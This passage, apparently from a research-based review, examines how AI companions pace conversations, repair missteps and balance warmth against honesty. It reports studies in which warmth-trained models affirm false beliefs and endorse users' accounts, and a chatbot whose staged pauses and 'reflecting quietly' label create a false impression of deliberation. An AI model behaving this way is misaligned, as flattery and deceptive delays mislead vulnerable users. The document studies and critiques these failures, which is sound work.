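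Shah and colleagues recommend that the coach treat such pushback as engagement and change the deadline or ask what would be realistic, rather than try harder to motivate the student. This fits what reactance predicts, but the study can't confirm it because every student had the same coach. The coach's instructions also invited students to set goals, which probably produced some of the students' initiative. The study lasted only a week and excluded students with more severe symptoms of depression.

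Two exchanges show how hard it is to guess someone's pace. The coach asked one student whether they wanted to discuss another area when the student was already tired. It asked another whether they were ready to wind down for the day, but that student wanted to keep working to have less stress later in the week. The coach guessed wrong both times, but because it had asked, both students could correct it.

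### Coaches that only ask questions

If advising too early is a common mistake, a designer might make an AI coach ask more questions. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Substance over Style* after interviewing 11 professional sleep, fitness and life coaches. The coaches said they find out a client's purpose, constraints and earlier attempts before recommending anything, reflect back what they have heard, and revise the recommendation when the client objects. They also described a constant tension between learning more and saying something useful.

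The team built five coaches on Gemini 1.5 Pro. One was *directive* and gave solutions from the start. Two were *interrogative* and collected information for as long as they could before recommending anything. Two were *facilitative* and asked some questions before making a timely recommendation and ending the conversation. The interrogative and facilitative styles each had a basic version and an "expert" version with more detailed instructions based on the interviews.

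A single prompt couldn't reliably get the model to stop asking questions at the right time. For the interrogative and facilitative coaches, the researchers therefore split each turn into two steps. The model first answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was time to make a recommendation, and then wrote the reply. Other developers could copy this approach because it records the decision to advise in the logs, where an auditor can check it.

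Thirty-one people talked to all five coaches about a concern of their own choosing and ranked them.

| Coach | Ranked first or second overall |
|---|---|
| Expert facilitative | 61% |
| Basic facilitative | 58% |
| Directive | 42% |
| Basic interrogative | 35% |
| Expert interrogative | 3% |

The expert interrogative coach came last even though its instructions contained the same professional advice as the winner's. Users abandoned 71% of their conversations with it, compared with 16–19% for the facilitative coaches. One said the conversation felt one-sided, and another had to steer it back to the original topic. Users were also less satisfied when a coach explored the motivation behind their goals. This may reflect how often the least popular coach did this, not the questions themselves, since some users praised them for getting to the cause of a problem.

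So people preferred premature advice to no advice. The directive coach, which behaved much like an ordinary assistant, was more popular than both interrogative ones. Among users with at least moderate chatbot experience, 29% ranked it first, but none of the less experienced users did. That last group was tiny, so the difference may be due to chance, but people may also have grown used to assistants that answer immediately.

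Auditors would like to automate this kind of evaluation. In the same study, another Gemini model rated the quality of the working relationship in the conversations, and its scores barely agreed with the users' (0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Human experts' scores were closer to the users', at 0.48. A team that wants to know whether its coach asks too many questions should therefore ask its users.

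Some people with mental health conditions also want structure quickly. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who had used general chatbots for support. Several valued being able to type at their own speed and avoid topics they didn't want to discuss. One liked being able to ask for five things to do that week and get them. Another found ChatGPT more to the point than therapy, which could drift off topic. These participants all wanted to set the pace themselves, which for some meant going faster.

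### Five kinds of pause

Pacing involves silence as well as the order of moves. People use silence in conversation, and researchers have tried to give chatbots some of it. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) watched ten counselling videos on YouTube and classified 289 moments into five types, based on how quickly the listener responded and why.

| Type | When the listener used it | Typical pause | Share of moments |
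|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective silence | The speaker shared an experience or a feeling | 1–2 seconds, partway through the reply | 21% |
| Facilitative silence | The speaker was vague or trailed off | 2–3 seconds | 31% |
| Empathic silence | The speaker was deep in an emotion or held a harsh, fixed belief | 2–15 seconds | 16% |
| Holding space | The speaker was in intense pain | 3–16 seconds | 2% |
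| Immediate response | The speaker asked for information or advice | None | 29% |

Even in counselling, listeners answered at once in more than a quarter of these moments. The long silences that people associate with therapy were rare. Holding space occurred only six times in ten videos, five of them in one video, so the figures for its length are little more than anecdotal evidence.

The team then built a chatbot on GPT-4o that matched each message to one of eight strategies of these types and paused before or during its reply for a length of time suited to that strategy. Its choice of strategy agreed with the researchers' 86% of the time. In the experiment, 25 people used this version and 25 used one that replied as fast as it could. Everyone acted out a career problem and a relationship problem for at least ten minutes each.

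The next table shows the size of each reliable difference in favour of the paced version. Sizes are given as correlations, where 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Measure | Career | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of listening | 0.34 | Not reliable |
| Affective trust | 0.32 | Not reliable |
| Cognitive trust | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Human-likeness | 0.36 | 0.30 |
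| Smoothness | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Interactivity | 0.48 | 0.43 |

In the career conversation, the paced version scored higher than the fast one on seven-point scales, with 5.74 against 5.05 for listening and 5.45 against 4.73 for affective trust. Its users also wrote more emotional words, referred to themselves more and took many more turns. Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust rose only in the career conversation because people there wanted considered advice and a pause made the advice seem considered.

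It is hard to know how much of this came from the timing, because the paced version also had different instructions, such as to reflect back a feeling or ask a vague person to say more. It also displayed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly" while people waited. Jiang and colleagues found that the two versions' replies were about equally similar in meaning, but their measure compares overall content and could easily miss whether a reply acknowledged a feeling before giving advice.

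The questionnaire also favoured the paced version, because one of the three questions about affective trust asked whether the chatbot's pace made it seem caring, and the only question about interactivity asked whether its pace was interactive. Of the twelve comparisons in the table, only the two for interactivity would survive a strict correction for multiple testing. All the participants had East Asian backgrounds, and silence can mean respect in one culture and awkwardness in another.

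The pauses annoyed some people. One wondered if the system was broken, another forgot what they were going to say, and a third said that a slow AI hadn't even put in the effort. Pauses are riskier in voice calls. According to research cited in *HEART*, people usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, and a gap of more than a second starts to feel like a disruption. Jiang and colleagues warn that three seconds of silence on a call may sound like a lost connection, and that someone in a crisis could mistake a long pause for abandonment.

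### When a pause is honest

In this experiment, the chatbot chose a strategy, looked up how long to wait and held back its reply for that long. It used the same underlying model as the fast version and did no extra thinking during the wait. Yet participants spoke of "serious thinking", deliberation and special attention. One had asked whether it was all right to check a partner's phone. The chatbot took longer than usual and disagreed, and the participant found the delayed answer more convincing than a quick one would have been.

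This is a persuasive effect on a real moral question, and it depends on a false belief about what the software was doing. The delay also made users feel more cared for, raising affective trust without changing their view of the chatbot's competence. The label "Assistant is reflecting quietly" fails the question about false statements in the working test for manipulation, and an unlabelled delay chosen to give the same impression is no better.

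An added delay before a chat reply usually gives the user nothing except the impression that someone is thinking, because they took all the time they wanted before pressing send. A defender could answer that people stage pauses too. A doctor who already knows the test results may wait a moment before speaking, and nobody calls that deceit, but that pause gives the patient time to prepare.

Some delays give people time they need. Many people send a thought in pieces, so "I didn't get the job" may arrive five seconds before "I feel stupid for having hoped." A companion that replies instantly will answer the first message while the person is typing the more important one. Waiting a few seconds lets them finish. Slower output can also help. Two participants said it let them read each line without scrolling back. Pauses are also a necessary part of a breathing exercise that someone has agreed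 to.

In each of these cases, the company could tell users the reason without spoiling the effect. "Waiting in case you want to add something" is true and works just as well once people know it, while "Waiting so that you'll feel listened to" would probably stop working. When a newer model needs ten seconds to reason about a hard question, "Working on it" is a fine label. Jiang and colleagues suggest presenting this computing time as a thoughtful silence in supportive conversations, but a label about reflecting on someone's grief would be false if the model was checking a date.

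They also suggest saving long pauses for replies the system is highly confident in, because a platitude is worse after a long wait than after a short one. They cite earlier work in which slow answers from an algorithm raised trust when its advice was accurate and lowered it when the advice was wrong. Their suggestion would prevent some disappointments, but it would also make the system seem to be making an effort where that impression persuades people most, and a confident system can still be wrong.

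A fairer experiment would show people identical replies in three ways: immediately, after a delay, and after the same delay with a statement that a timer caused it. If the delay increased trust only without the statement, the increase came from a false belief about what caused the delay.

In text, a companion gives people room mostly by replying briefly and then waiting, so they can answer in a minute or the next day. The experimental chatbot didn't quite allow this, because it sent a message such as "I'm still here if you want to continue" whenever someone had been inactive for 60 seconds. That is a short wait for a system designed around the value of silence. These check-ins may also have increased the number of turns, which the study counted as engagement.

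### The late-night message over four turns

*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) compares two ways of supporting someone who is afraid of freezing in a technical interview. An ordinary model affirms the person, then suggests options twice. The paper's model clarifies the problem and acknowledges how earlier failures have hurt the person's confidence before planning two low-pressure steps with them. Both conversations included reasonable advice to practice, but the ordinary model gave it before dealing with the fear. The conversation that starts with the late-night message about the job can also go wrong if advice comes too early.

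In a hurried version, the job seeker writes, "I didn't get the job. I feel stupid for having hoped," and the companion answers, "You're not stupid! Ask them for feedback, refresh your CV and apply for three similar roles this week." When the job seeker says they have already asked for feedback, the companion offers a template for a follow-up email. The job seeker writes that it isn't really about the feedback, and the companion says rejection is a normal part of any search and recommends keeping a journal. The job seeker writes "ok thanks," and the companion replies "Great!" and offers to remind them about the applications at nine.

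The companion has made six suggestions in four turns, counting the reminder, and has learned almost nothing. Its first sentence contradicted the person's feeling, which is bypassing. It then kept pressing for action after two clear signs that the person wanted something else, which is pushiness. A system that counts agreement would probably record the "ok thanks" as a success.

In a better-paced version, the companion waits a few seconds in case the job seeker has more to say, then writes, "You'd let yourself want it, so being turned down hurts more. What was it about this one?" The job seeker replies that they had told their sister the job was almost certain, and now they have to ring her. The companion says, "So tonight the phone call is hanging over you more than the job hunt." The job seeker agrees and says they keep rehearsing it. The companion says, "I have one idea about the call,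 if you'd like it. We can also leave it there for tonight." The job seeker wants to hear it. The companion says, "You could text her first: 'Didn't get it. I'll ring when I feel like talking.' Would that work with her, or would she ring straight away?"

This exchange also takes four turns and ends in advice, but the companion makes only one suggestion, about a problem it couldn't have known about at the start. The job seeker had a chance to refuse the advice, and the closing question invites them to correct it. If they say that a text would only worry the sister, the companion has to change the plan. It would also have had to repair the conversation if the question about the job had annoyed them.

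At breakfast the same person writes, "Can you fix my CV? The deadline's at noon." A companion that has learned to listen might answer, "It sounds as if noon is weighing on you." The job seeker agrees and asks again for help with the CV, and the companion replies, "What would a good CV mean to you?" Each reply would look good on a checklist for empathy, but by the third one the job seeker has lost ten minutes and is probably angry. They need a reply like "Paste it in with the job advert, and I'll start with whatever matters most for this role." If the phone call to the sister comes up again, they can talk about it after noon.

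## Noticing a misstep and repairing it

Any AI companion will sometimes use the wrong tone or advise too early, because it has to guess what people want. People often misjudge each other too. Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022), in *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, cite the psychologist Ed Tronick, whose research on parents and infants suggested that people are out of step as much as 70% of the time. Tronick thought that recovering from these mismatches teaches people that repair is possible.

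A rupture is a strain in the working relationship. It may be a disagreement about goals or tasks, or a loss of trust or respect. In a *withdrawal* rupture, one person moves away from the other, for example by going quiet, changing the subject or going along with something to avoid an argument. In a *confrontation* rupture, one person moves against the other by complaining, criticising or trying to take control.

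Researchers use the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), which has 14 markers, to find ruptures in recorded sessions. The examples here show what the job seeker might write to a companion.

| Withdrawal | Confrontation |
|---|---|
| Denial: "I'm fine, it was only a job." | Rejecting a suggestion: "A journal won't help." |
| Minimal response: "ok" | Self-defence: "I did prepare, you know." |
| Abstract talk: "Rejection is part of any labour market." | Pressure: "Just tell me how to get hired by Friday." |
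| Storytelling or a change of subject: "Anyway, my neighbour's got a dog." | Complaint about the helper: "You're not listening." |
| Deference: "You're probably right. Whatever you think." | Complaint about an activity: "These exercises are pointless." |
| Feeling that doesn't match the content: "Six weeks wasted, hahaha" | Complaint about the arrangements: "Why do you always message at nine?" |
| Self-criticism or hopelessness: "I'd mess up the next one too." | Complaint about progress: "Three weeks of this and nothing's changed." |

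Observers see many ruptures that therapy patients don't report. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) describes a study of 151 sessions with five patients. The patients reported ruptures in 42% of the sessions, while observers reading the transcripts found them in 77%, and the two sets of reports weren't significantly associated. A companion that relies on a thumbs-down button will therefore probably miss a lot of strain, especially with people too polite to press it.

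But a companion shouldn't treat every marker as an alarm, because stopping to discuss each short answer would make it unbearable. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) reports that observers in two studies found withdrawal in every session. With the 3RS, only confrontation predicted how treatment turned out.

### Does repair help?

*Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with somewhat worse therapy outcomes, with a correlation of −0.21. Repair is associated with better outcomes. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), a chapter with the same title as the 2011 article, pooled 11 studies of 1,314 patients and compared those whose ruptures were repaired with those whose ruptures weren't. It found a moderate correlation of 0.29 between repair and a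 good outcome (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47).

These correlations don't show that repair helps patients improve, since a patient who is already improving may find it easier to forgive a clumsy therapist. Studies that train therapists to repair ruptures test this more directly, and their results are weaker. In the six training studies in the 2019 chapter, the link between training and patients' outcomes was small (0.11) and not statistically significant.

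The evidence on dropout is consistent with the evidence on outcomes. Safran and colleagues report that repair predicted staying in treatment and that unresolved ruptures predicted leaving. In a small experiment, patients whose therapy was going badly could switch to another kind, and those assigned to a repair-focused therapy were more likely to stay than those assigned to a standard one. Lower dropout is good in therapy because a patient who leaves early misses the rest of the treatment, but it is ambiguous for an AI companion. A company could easily count it as proof of good repair when its users would have been better off leaving.

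### Recognising a rupture and repairing one

Jeongah Lee and colleagues tested language models on noticing and repairing missteps in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*. They adapted 21 conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot from the 3RS manual. Each was about five turns long. Fourteen had a single type of rupture and seven had a mixture. Twenty-two mental health experts, including psychologists, social workers and doctoral students, each read seven conversations. They identified each rupture, described how they would repair it, and rated repairs written by three models from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective).

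| | Matched the broad category | Matched the exact marker | Average rating of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 2.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95.2% | 3.14 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 100% | 90.5% | 2.88 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 55.8% | Not rated |

The models were nearly perfect at naming ruptures, but their repairs were mediocre, averaging 2.99, with no reliable overall difference between models.

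The models mostly identified ruptures by quoting an explicit phrase and matching it to a category. The experts combined clues from several turns and were less certain. One noticed that a user was describing a fight with her sister while laughing and adding smileys. Another wouldn't call a short answer a rupture without knowing whether the person always wrote that way. That caution lowers scores on this test, but it is sensible because someone who usually gives short answers hasn't necessarily withdrawn.

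The identification scores also aren't evidence that models notice ruptures better than clinicians do. The models' prompt included the manual's definition of every marker, and the conversations came from the same manual. Experts who knew the 3RS fairly well matched the broad category 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the others, while years of clinical experience made no reliable difference. The test therefore partly measured knowledge of the 3RS. All seven experts who read one conversation labelled as defensiveness chose minimal response instead, so that label may be wrong.

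The experts mainly complained that the models rushed the repairs. In one conversation, the user wanted to explain the background, but a model kept pushing a twice-a-week plan. The models also told people what they were feeling instead of asking, such as by assuming that someone was in a lot of pain. Some replies validated too much. One expert found "you're absolutely right" slightly off, and another said that becoming sincere only after the user complained looked like a frantic attempt at repair. But the experts disagreed about validation, and some thought it was what the models did best. Several considered the replies a reasonable first step.

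The models also used a narrow range of repair strategies. The manual lists ten, and the experts as a group used all of them. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations, and ChatGPT validated the user's defensiveness in 10. Experts validated people too, but usually to lead into further questions.

Some of this may be due to the instructions. The prompt made each model choose one strategy and reply in one sentence, while the experts could describe several steps. A single sentence that must both acknowledge a problem and move the conversation along will often sound rushed. The experts also didn't rate any repairs written by people, so nobody knows whether a therapist's one-sentence attempt would have scored above 2.99. They knew that AI had written the replies, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling. Most importantly, no live user responded to these repairs,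 so the ratings reflect only clinicians' views, and users might have reacted quite differently.

*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated clients, but let the conversation continue after the first attempt. In 228 sessions, separate sets of AI agents played the counsellor and the client. The client's hidden state worsened when the counsellor did something the client was sensitive to, but the counsellor saw only the conversation. It detected 57 of 59 major ruptures within two turns, but only 95 of 117 minor ones. By the simulator's own rules, it also resolved nearly all the major ones. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that real people would be harder to read, because the simulated clients expressed strain through markers assigned to them in advance.

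Their rules for what counts as repair are more useful to a designer than these success rates. The counsellor gets full credit for naming the change in the conversation or the client's reaction, asking what happened for the client, or acknowledging its own part and staying on that subject. It gets none for being warm, slowing down, sympathising with the client's problem, or validating the client and then returning to the task while the client is still guarded. An auditor could apply the same rules to a companion's transcripts, where sympathy might otherwise be mistaken for repair.

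### A repair in five steps

A companion can repair most missteps by noticing the strain, naming its own mistake, asking what the person wants, adjusting, and checking whether that helped. The order is flexible. *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair* (2022) examined six therapy cases and found that therapists combined repair strategies in different ways and not always in the same order.

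Suppose a companion answers the late-night message about the job with "Their loss! Chin up, superstar, the right one's out there!" and the job seeker writes back, "haha yeah i guess."

To notice the problem, the companion can compare the job seeker's latest reply with their previous message. A minute ago they wrote two full sentences, and now they have written three words and a laugh. That could mean withdrawal or just tiredness. The companion's own last message is better evidence of a misstep, because it answered shame with a pep talk. A system can check its replies for this kind of mismatch even when the user's reaction reveals nothing.

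Next it should *name* what it did, such as by saying "That was too cheerful for what you'd just told me." This describes the companion's mistake without guessing at the job seeker's feelings, as "I can see I've hurt you" would. Therapists sometimes also describe their own feelings about the conversation, as in Muran and colleagues' example, "I'm aware of feeling a little wary with you right now." A companion shouldn't copy this, because nobody can confirm that it feels wary.

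The companion can then ask one question that is easy to decline, such as "Do you want to talk about it, or leave it for tonight?" If the job seeker had instead complained, "Did you even read what I wrote?", asking what was wrong would only make them repeat themselves. The companion could reply, "You said you feel stupid for having hoped, and I gave you a pep talk. What would help more right now?"

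If the job seeker answers, "it's fine, i just can't do the superstar thing tonight," the companion has to adjust in a way that fits the objection. The job seeker has refused only the cheerleading, so the conversation can continue. Similarly, in Chai and colleagues' simulations, most of the limits clients set concerned how the counsellor did something (75), and few ruled out the activity itself (17). A good reply would be "Okay, no pep talks. You'd let yourself want this one." If the companion has a memory, it can save the preference where the user can see and delete it.

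This is a bad moment to point out that the job seeker always laughs things off, even if it's true. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) found that interventions aimed at change, such as highlighting someone's patterns of behaviour, generally got lower ratings for use during a rupture but good ratings for later sessions.

The companion can usually check the repair by reading the next message. If the job seeker starts writing in full sentences again, the repair has probably worked. If they still seem guarded, the companion can ask once whether this is any better. In Chai and colleagues' system, the counsellor accepts the answer to a brief check-in, then leaves the subject alone for two turns unless a new strain appears. If the client says nothing is wrong, the counsellor goes back to the work. Companions need a similar limit, because repeatedly asking "Are we okay?" is pushy and makes the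 user responsible for reassuring the software.

### Appeasement is not repair

A system can also respond to a complaint by giving in. It might tell the job seeker, "You're absolutely right, I'm so sorry, that was awful of me. I'll never do it again." This sounds more apologetic than "That was too cheerful," but the companion hasn't shown that it knows what went wrong or asked the user anything. If it answers the next message about a setback with another "Chin up, superstar!", the apology hasn't changed its behavior.

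In rupture research, appeasement is a marker of withdrawal, and Muran and colleagues point out that both therapists and patients show these markers. A companion that drops its view to end an argument therefore continues the rupture in a quieter form. The user may also feel obliged to comfort the companion, despite having just lost out on a job.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on trust in robots, reports that apologies, explanations and promises stop restoring trust as failures accumulate. A broken promise damages trust more than a simpler repair that fails. It is therefore risky for a companion to write "I'll never do it again", particularly if it won't remember the conversation the next day.

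A company that measures engagement may see appeasement as a success. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of how students used ChatGPT, found that apologies by the system were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement. This doesn't show that the apologies kept students engaged, or that the work improved afterwards. A better measure is whether the system repeats the mistake the user complained about.

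The difference between repair and appeasement matters most when the companion was right about the facts but wrong in its manner. Suppose the job seeker wants to send the recruiter a furious email at midnight. The companion replies, "Don't. You could lose a reference," and the job seeker writes, "You're supposed to be on my side." An appeasing companion would answer, "You're right, they deserve it. Send it." A companion repairing its misstep would say, "I went straight to the email and skipped how angry you are. I still think sending it tonight could hurt you. Do you want to write it here first, without sending it?" The companion admits its mistake in pacing but keeps the warning, because the email is still risky to send.

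## Comforting without simply agreeing

When the job seeker wanted to send a furious email at midnight, the companion admitted that it hadn't acknowledged their anger but stood by its warning. People find it hard to do both. They tell white lies and soften bad news, especially for friends who are already upset, and language models learn from their writing. Training a model to sound kinder might therefore also make it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear.

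### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 publicly shared conversations to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation but the same content. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

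According to the paper's summary, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The average increase was only 7.4 points on questions with no personal remarks attached, so the 10-to-30-point range must describe particular models and conditions. Even 7.4 points is a lot, because the original models got only 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task.

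The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* compares two replies to someone who asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," and added that many people believe he did escape.

People rarely ask a companion bare quiz questions, so the researchers added remarks to the same questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" or "I think the Earth is flat."

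| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap between the warm models and the originals by 60%, while anger and happiness made no reliable difference. This is worrying for AI companions because people often turn to them when sad. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

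A developer could easily miss this damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were somewhat shorter, but this explained very little of the increase in errors.

Any fine-tuning can harm a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations with cold replies. These were rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The effect of this training on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

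### The dispute over what caused the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data is the main cause of these declines. The shared conversations used for training are long and chatty, while the tests consist mostly of single factual questions. A model trained on one kind of text may get worse at the other, whatever its tone.

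To check, they rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its original size and used it to train three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites and a neutral version on the original replies. The neutral version got worse too. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral Llama's score fell by 0.14 on school mathematics and 0.09 on common misconceptions, and neutral DeepSeek's fell by 0.27 on mathematics. The warm versions generally did no worse than the neutral ones, and sometimes did better.

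This is a fair objection to blaming the whole loss on warmth. But the cold models in the earlier study were also trained on chatty conversations and stayed about as accurate as the original models. If the conversations alone had caused the loss, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

The two controls may have given different results because the experiments differed. Shi and colleagues used far more conversations and smaller models, with about 8 billion parameters compared with at least 32 billion for the cold-trained models. Small models may forget more during fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also trained their neutral models on the original ChatGPT replies rather than rewritten ones, so tone may not have been the only difference between the versions.

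The cold control is also imperfect, because training a model to be direct might make it more accurate, which could hide some general harm from fine-tuning. The gap between warm and cold models is therefore good evidence that tone matters, but it can't show how much of the warm models' loss of accuracy came from warmth. Testing a neutral version of the same larger models would help to settle that. Kirk and colleagues provide some independent evidence that warmth matters, since sycophancy rose with warmth when they used a steering vector instead of fine-tuning.

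### Giving each task its own tone

Shi and colleagues' second experiment is more useful to designers. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and they assigned a tone to each kind of task. Replies were direct for mathematics, logic and legal questions, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm only for emotional support, which made up about a sixth of the data. For comparison, they trained other models on the same questions with warm replies throughout.

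This training did much less general damage than the shared conversations had. The results on MASK, a test of honesty, fit the paper's argument less well. MASK checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives without pressure, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Before training | Warm for every task | Tone by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
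| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Warmth in every reply lowered honesty in all three models, and each did better when its tone depended on the task. The questions were the same, so a mismatch between chatty data and factual tests can't explain the difference between the last two columns. The paper's abstract states that warmth "is not the root cause", but its table suggests that warmth in every reply was one cause.

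These results also need caution. MASK has only 125 questions, so Qwen's drop of 0.09 amounts to about 11 answers and could be chance, while Llama's amounts to about 29. In the first experiment, Qwen's honesty score had doubled after both neutral and warm training, which suggests that much besides tone affects the score. The second experiment had no neutral version. A firm reply to a mistaken claim also probably contains more correction than a warm one, so the models may have learned from the replies' content as well as their tone.

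Uniform warmth still matched or beat assigning tone by task on common misconceptions and medical knowledge, and the uniformly warm models usually sounded more empathetic. A developer who assigns tone by task may therefore get a more honest but somewhat less comforting model.

Neither kind of training fixed sycophancy. On a test that made models choose between agreeing and disagreeing with a user, the three original models avoided the sycophantic answer only 4–6% of the time. Tone-by-task training raised this to only 6–10%.

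Many companies that make AI companions control only the system prompt, where the effects of warmth are harder to predict. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm prompts harmed accuracy less, and less consistently, than warm training, but accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points when the user held a false belief. Shi and colleagues prompted Llama to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend. Its correct answers fell from 43% to 22% in medical reasoning but rose from 39% to 65% in mathematics, perhaps because the long instructions helped a weak model organise its work.

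A prompt that ranked accuracy above warmth raised Llama's honesty score from 0.50 to 0.85 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.12 to 0.66. But Llama still gave the sycophantic answer 77% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 89% of the time. Another prompt limited warmth to emotional topics. GPT-4o-mini applied it so strictly that its answers to counselling questions were less empathetic than under a prompt that forbade all emotional language.

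Assigning a tone to each task also fails when one message contains two tasks. Shi and colleagues imagine a student who has spent hours on a problem that everyone called easy and writes, "I feel so stupid." The student needs a correct solution and a kind word, but the kind word mustn't crowd out the solution, as happens in the goal displacement that Ariel and Laban measured. A designer could instead set the tone sentence by sentence, with a warm opening followed by a plain, exact explanation.

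To test such mixtures, the team added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. The remarks raised honesty scores in every Llama and DeepSeek version tested, and the gap between the warm models and the originals barely changed. This partly conflicts with the earlier finding that sadness makes warm models worse, although the two experiments used different models and mixed the emotions differently. Emotion did harm medical reasoning. The original Llama's score fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis services instead of answering a medical question.

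It may eventually be possible to target sycophantic agreement directly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small set of attention heads, which move information between words, carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. Disabling these heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. The study concerns stated opinions rather than warmth, but it suggests that a model can stop agreeing without losing what it knows.

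An AI companion can be warm without being less honest, but a developer who trains it for warmth and checks only the tone will probably make it somewhat less honest. To avoid that, developers need to know which parts of a comforting reply they can safely keep.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi and colleagues, who compared friend and therapist roles, divide emotional support into three kinds of behaviour. Suppose the job seeker tells their sister the news, then writes to the companion, "She only asked about it to make me feel small."

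| Behaviour | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Acknowledges feelings, calms the person or affirms their worth | "That was a painful thing to have to tell her today." |
| Reframing | Offers another interpretation, explains a common reaction or gently questions a moral judgment | "You'd told her it was almost certain. Could she have been hoping for good news?" |
| Endorsing | Agrees with the person's account of causes and motives, agrees with their moral judgment or raises the emotional intensity | "She obviously enjoys watching you fail." |

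Two AI judges scored 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 for these behaviours. Each form of soothing appeared in 80–93% of replies, each form of reframing in 68–85%, and each form of endorsing in 19–40%. How much a reply soothed was almost unrelated to how much it endorsed (correlation 0.04). A model can offer either comfort or agreement without the other, although the two may feel alike to the person receiving them.

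The friend and therapist personas each came from a two-sentence prompt. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how far each persona moved the replies from the model's default manner.

| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The therapist persona soothed at least as much as the friend persona while endorsing less, so a company can make a comforting product that doesn't take the user's side. These shifts are modest, but the prompts that caused them were very short, and neither mentioned agreement.

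The friend agreed with people's interpretations of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and with their moral judgments 7 points more often, but it was no more likely to heighten the emotion. An auditor who searches for outrage will therefore miss most of the extra endorsement, which comes in calm statements such as "It does sound as if she wanted to hurt you."

People venting also got more endorsement than people asking for advice, and the gap between friend and therapist was wider for them. This is unfortunate because the all-or-nothing claims common in venting are often worth re-examining.

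Sometimes, however, a companion should agree with the user. Someone whose employer has withheld their wages has been wronged, and suggesting that they see it from the employer's side would be insulting. To distinguish justified agreement from sycophancy, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and that shift makes the reply less sound, for instance by leaving a doubtful assumption unexamined or omitting a needed correction.

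Agreeing that the employer acted wrongly meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the facts support the user. Saying "She obviously enjoys watching you fail" meets all three, because the companion has never heard the sister's side. Warmth alone doesn't count under this rule. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 examples, and applying the third condition still takes judgment when nobody knows the facts, as in most family quarrels.

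### What ordinary raters miss

Developers often ask ordinary people to rate replies, but these raters may not notice endorsement. Chi and colleagues had 94 American adults look for each behaviour in replies to Reddit posts, with about three people judging each reply. Two annotators with clinical training judged a subset of the same replies. When both annotators found endorsement, most of a reply's lay raters also found it 60% of the time (sensitivity). When both found none, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time (specificity).

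Suppose a team checks 1,000 replies, of which 300 endorse the user's view. If the same rates apply to whole replies, the lay raters will:

- catch 300 × 0.60 = 180 of the endorsing replies
- miss the other 120
- wrongly flag 700 × 0.14 = 98 replies that don't endorse anything.

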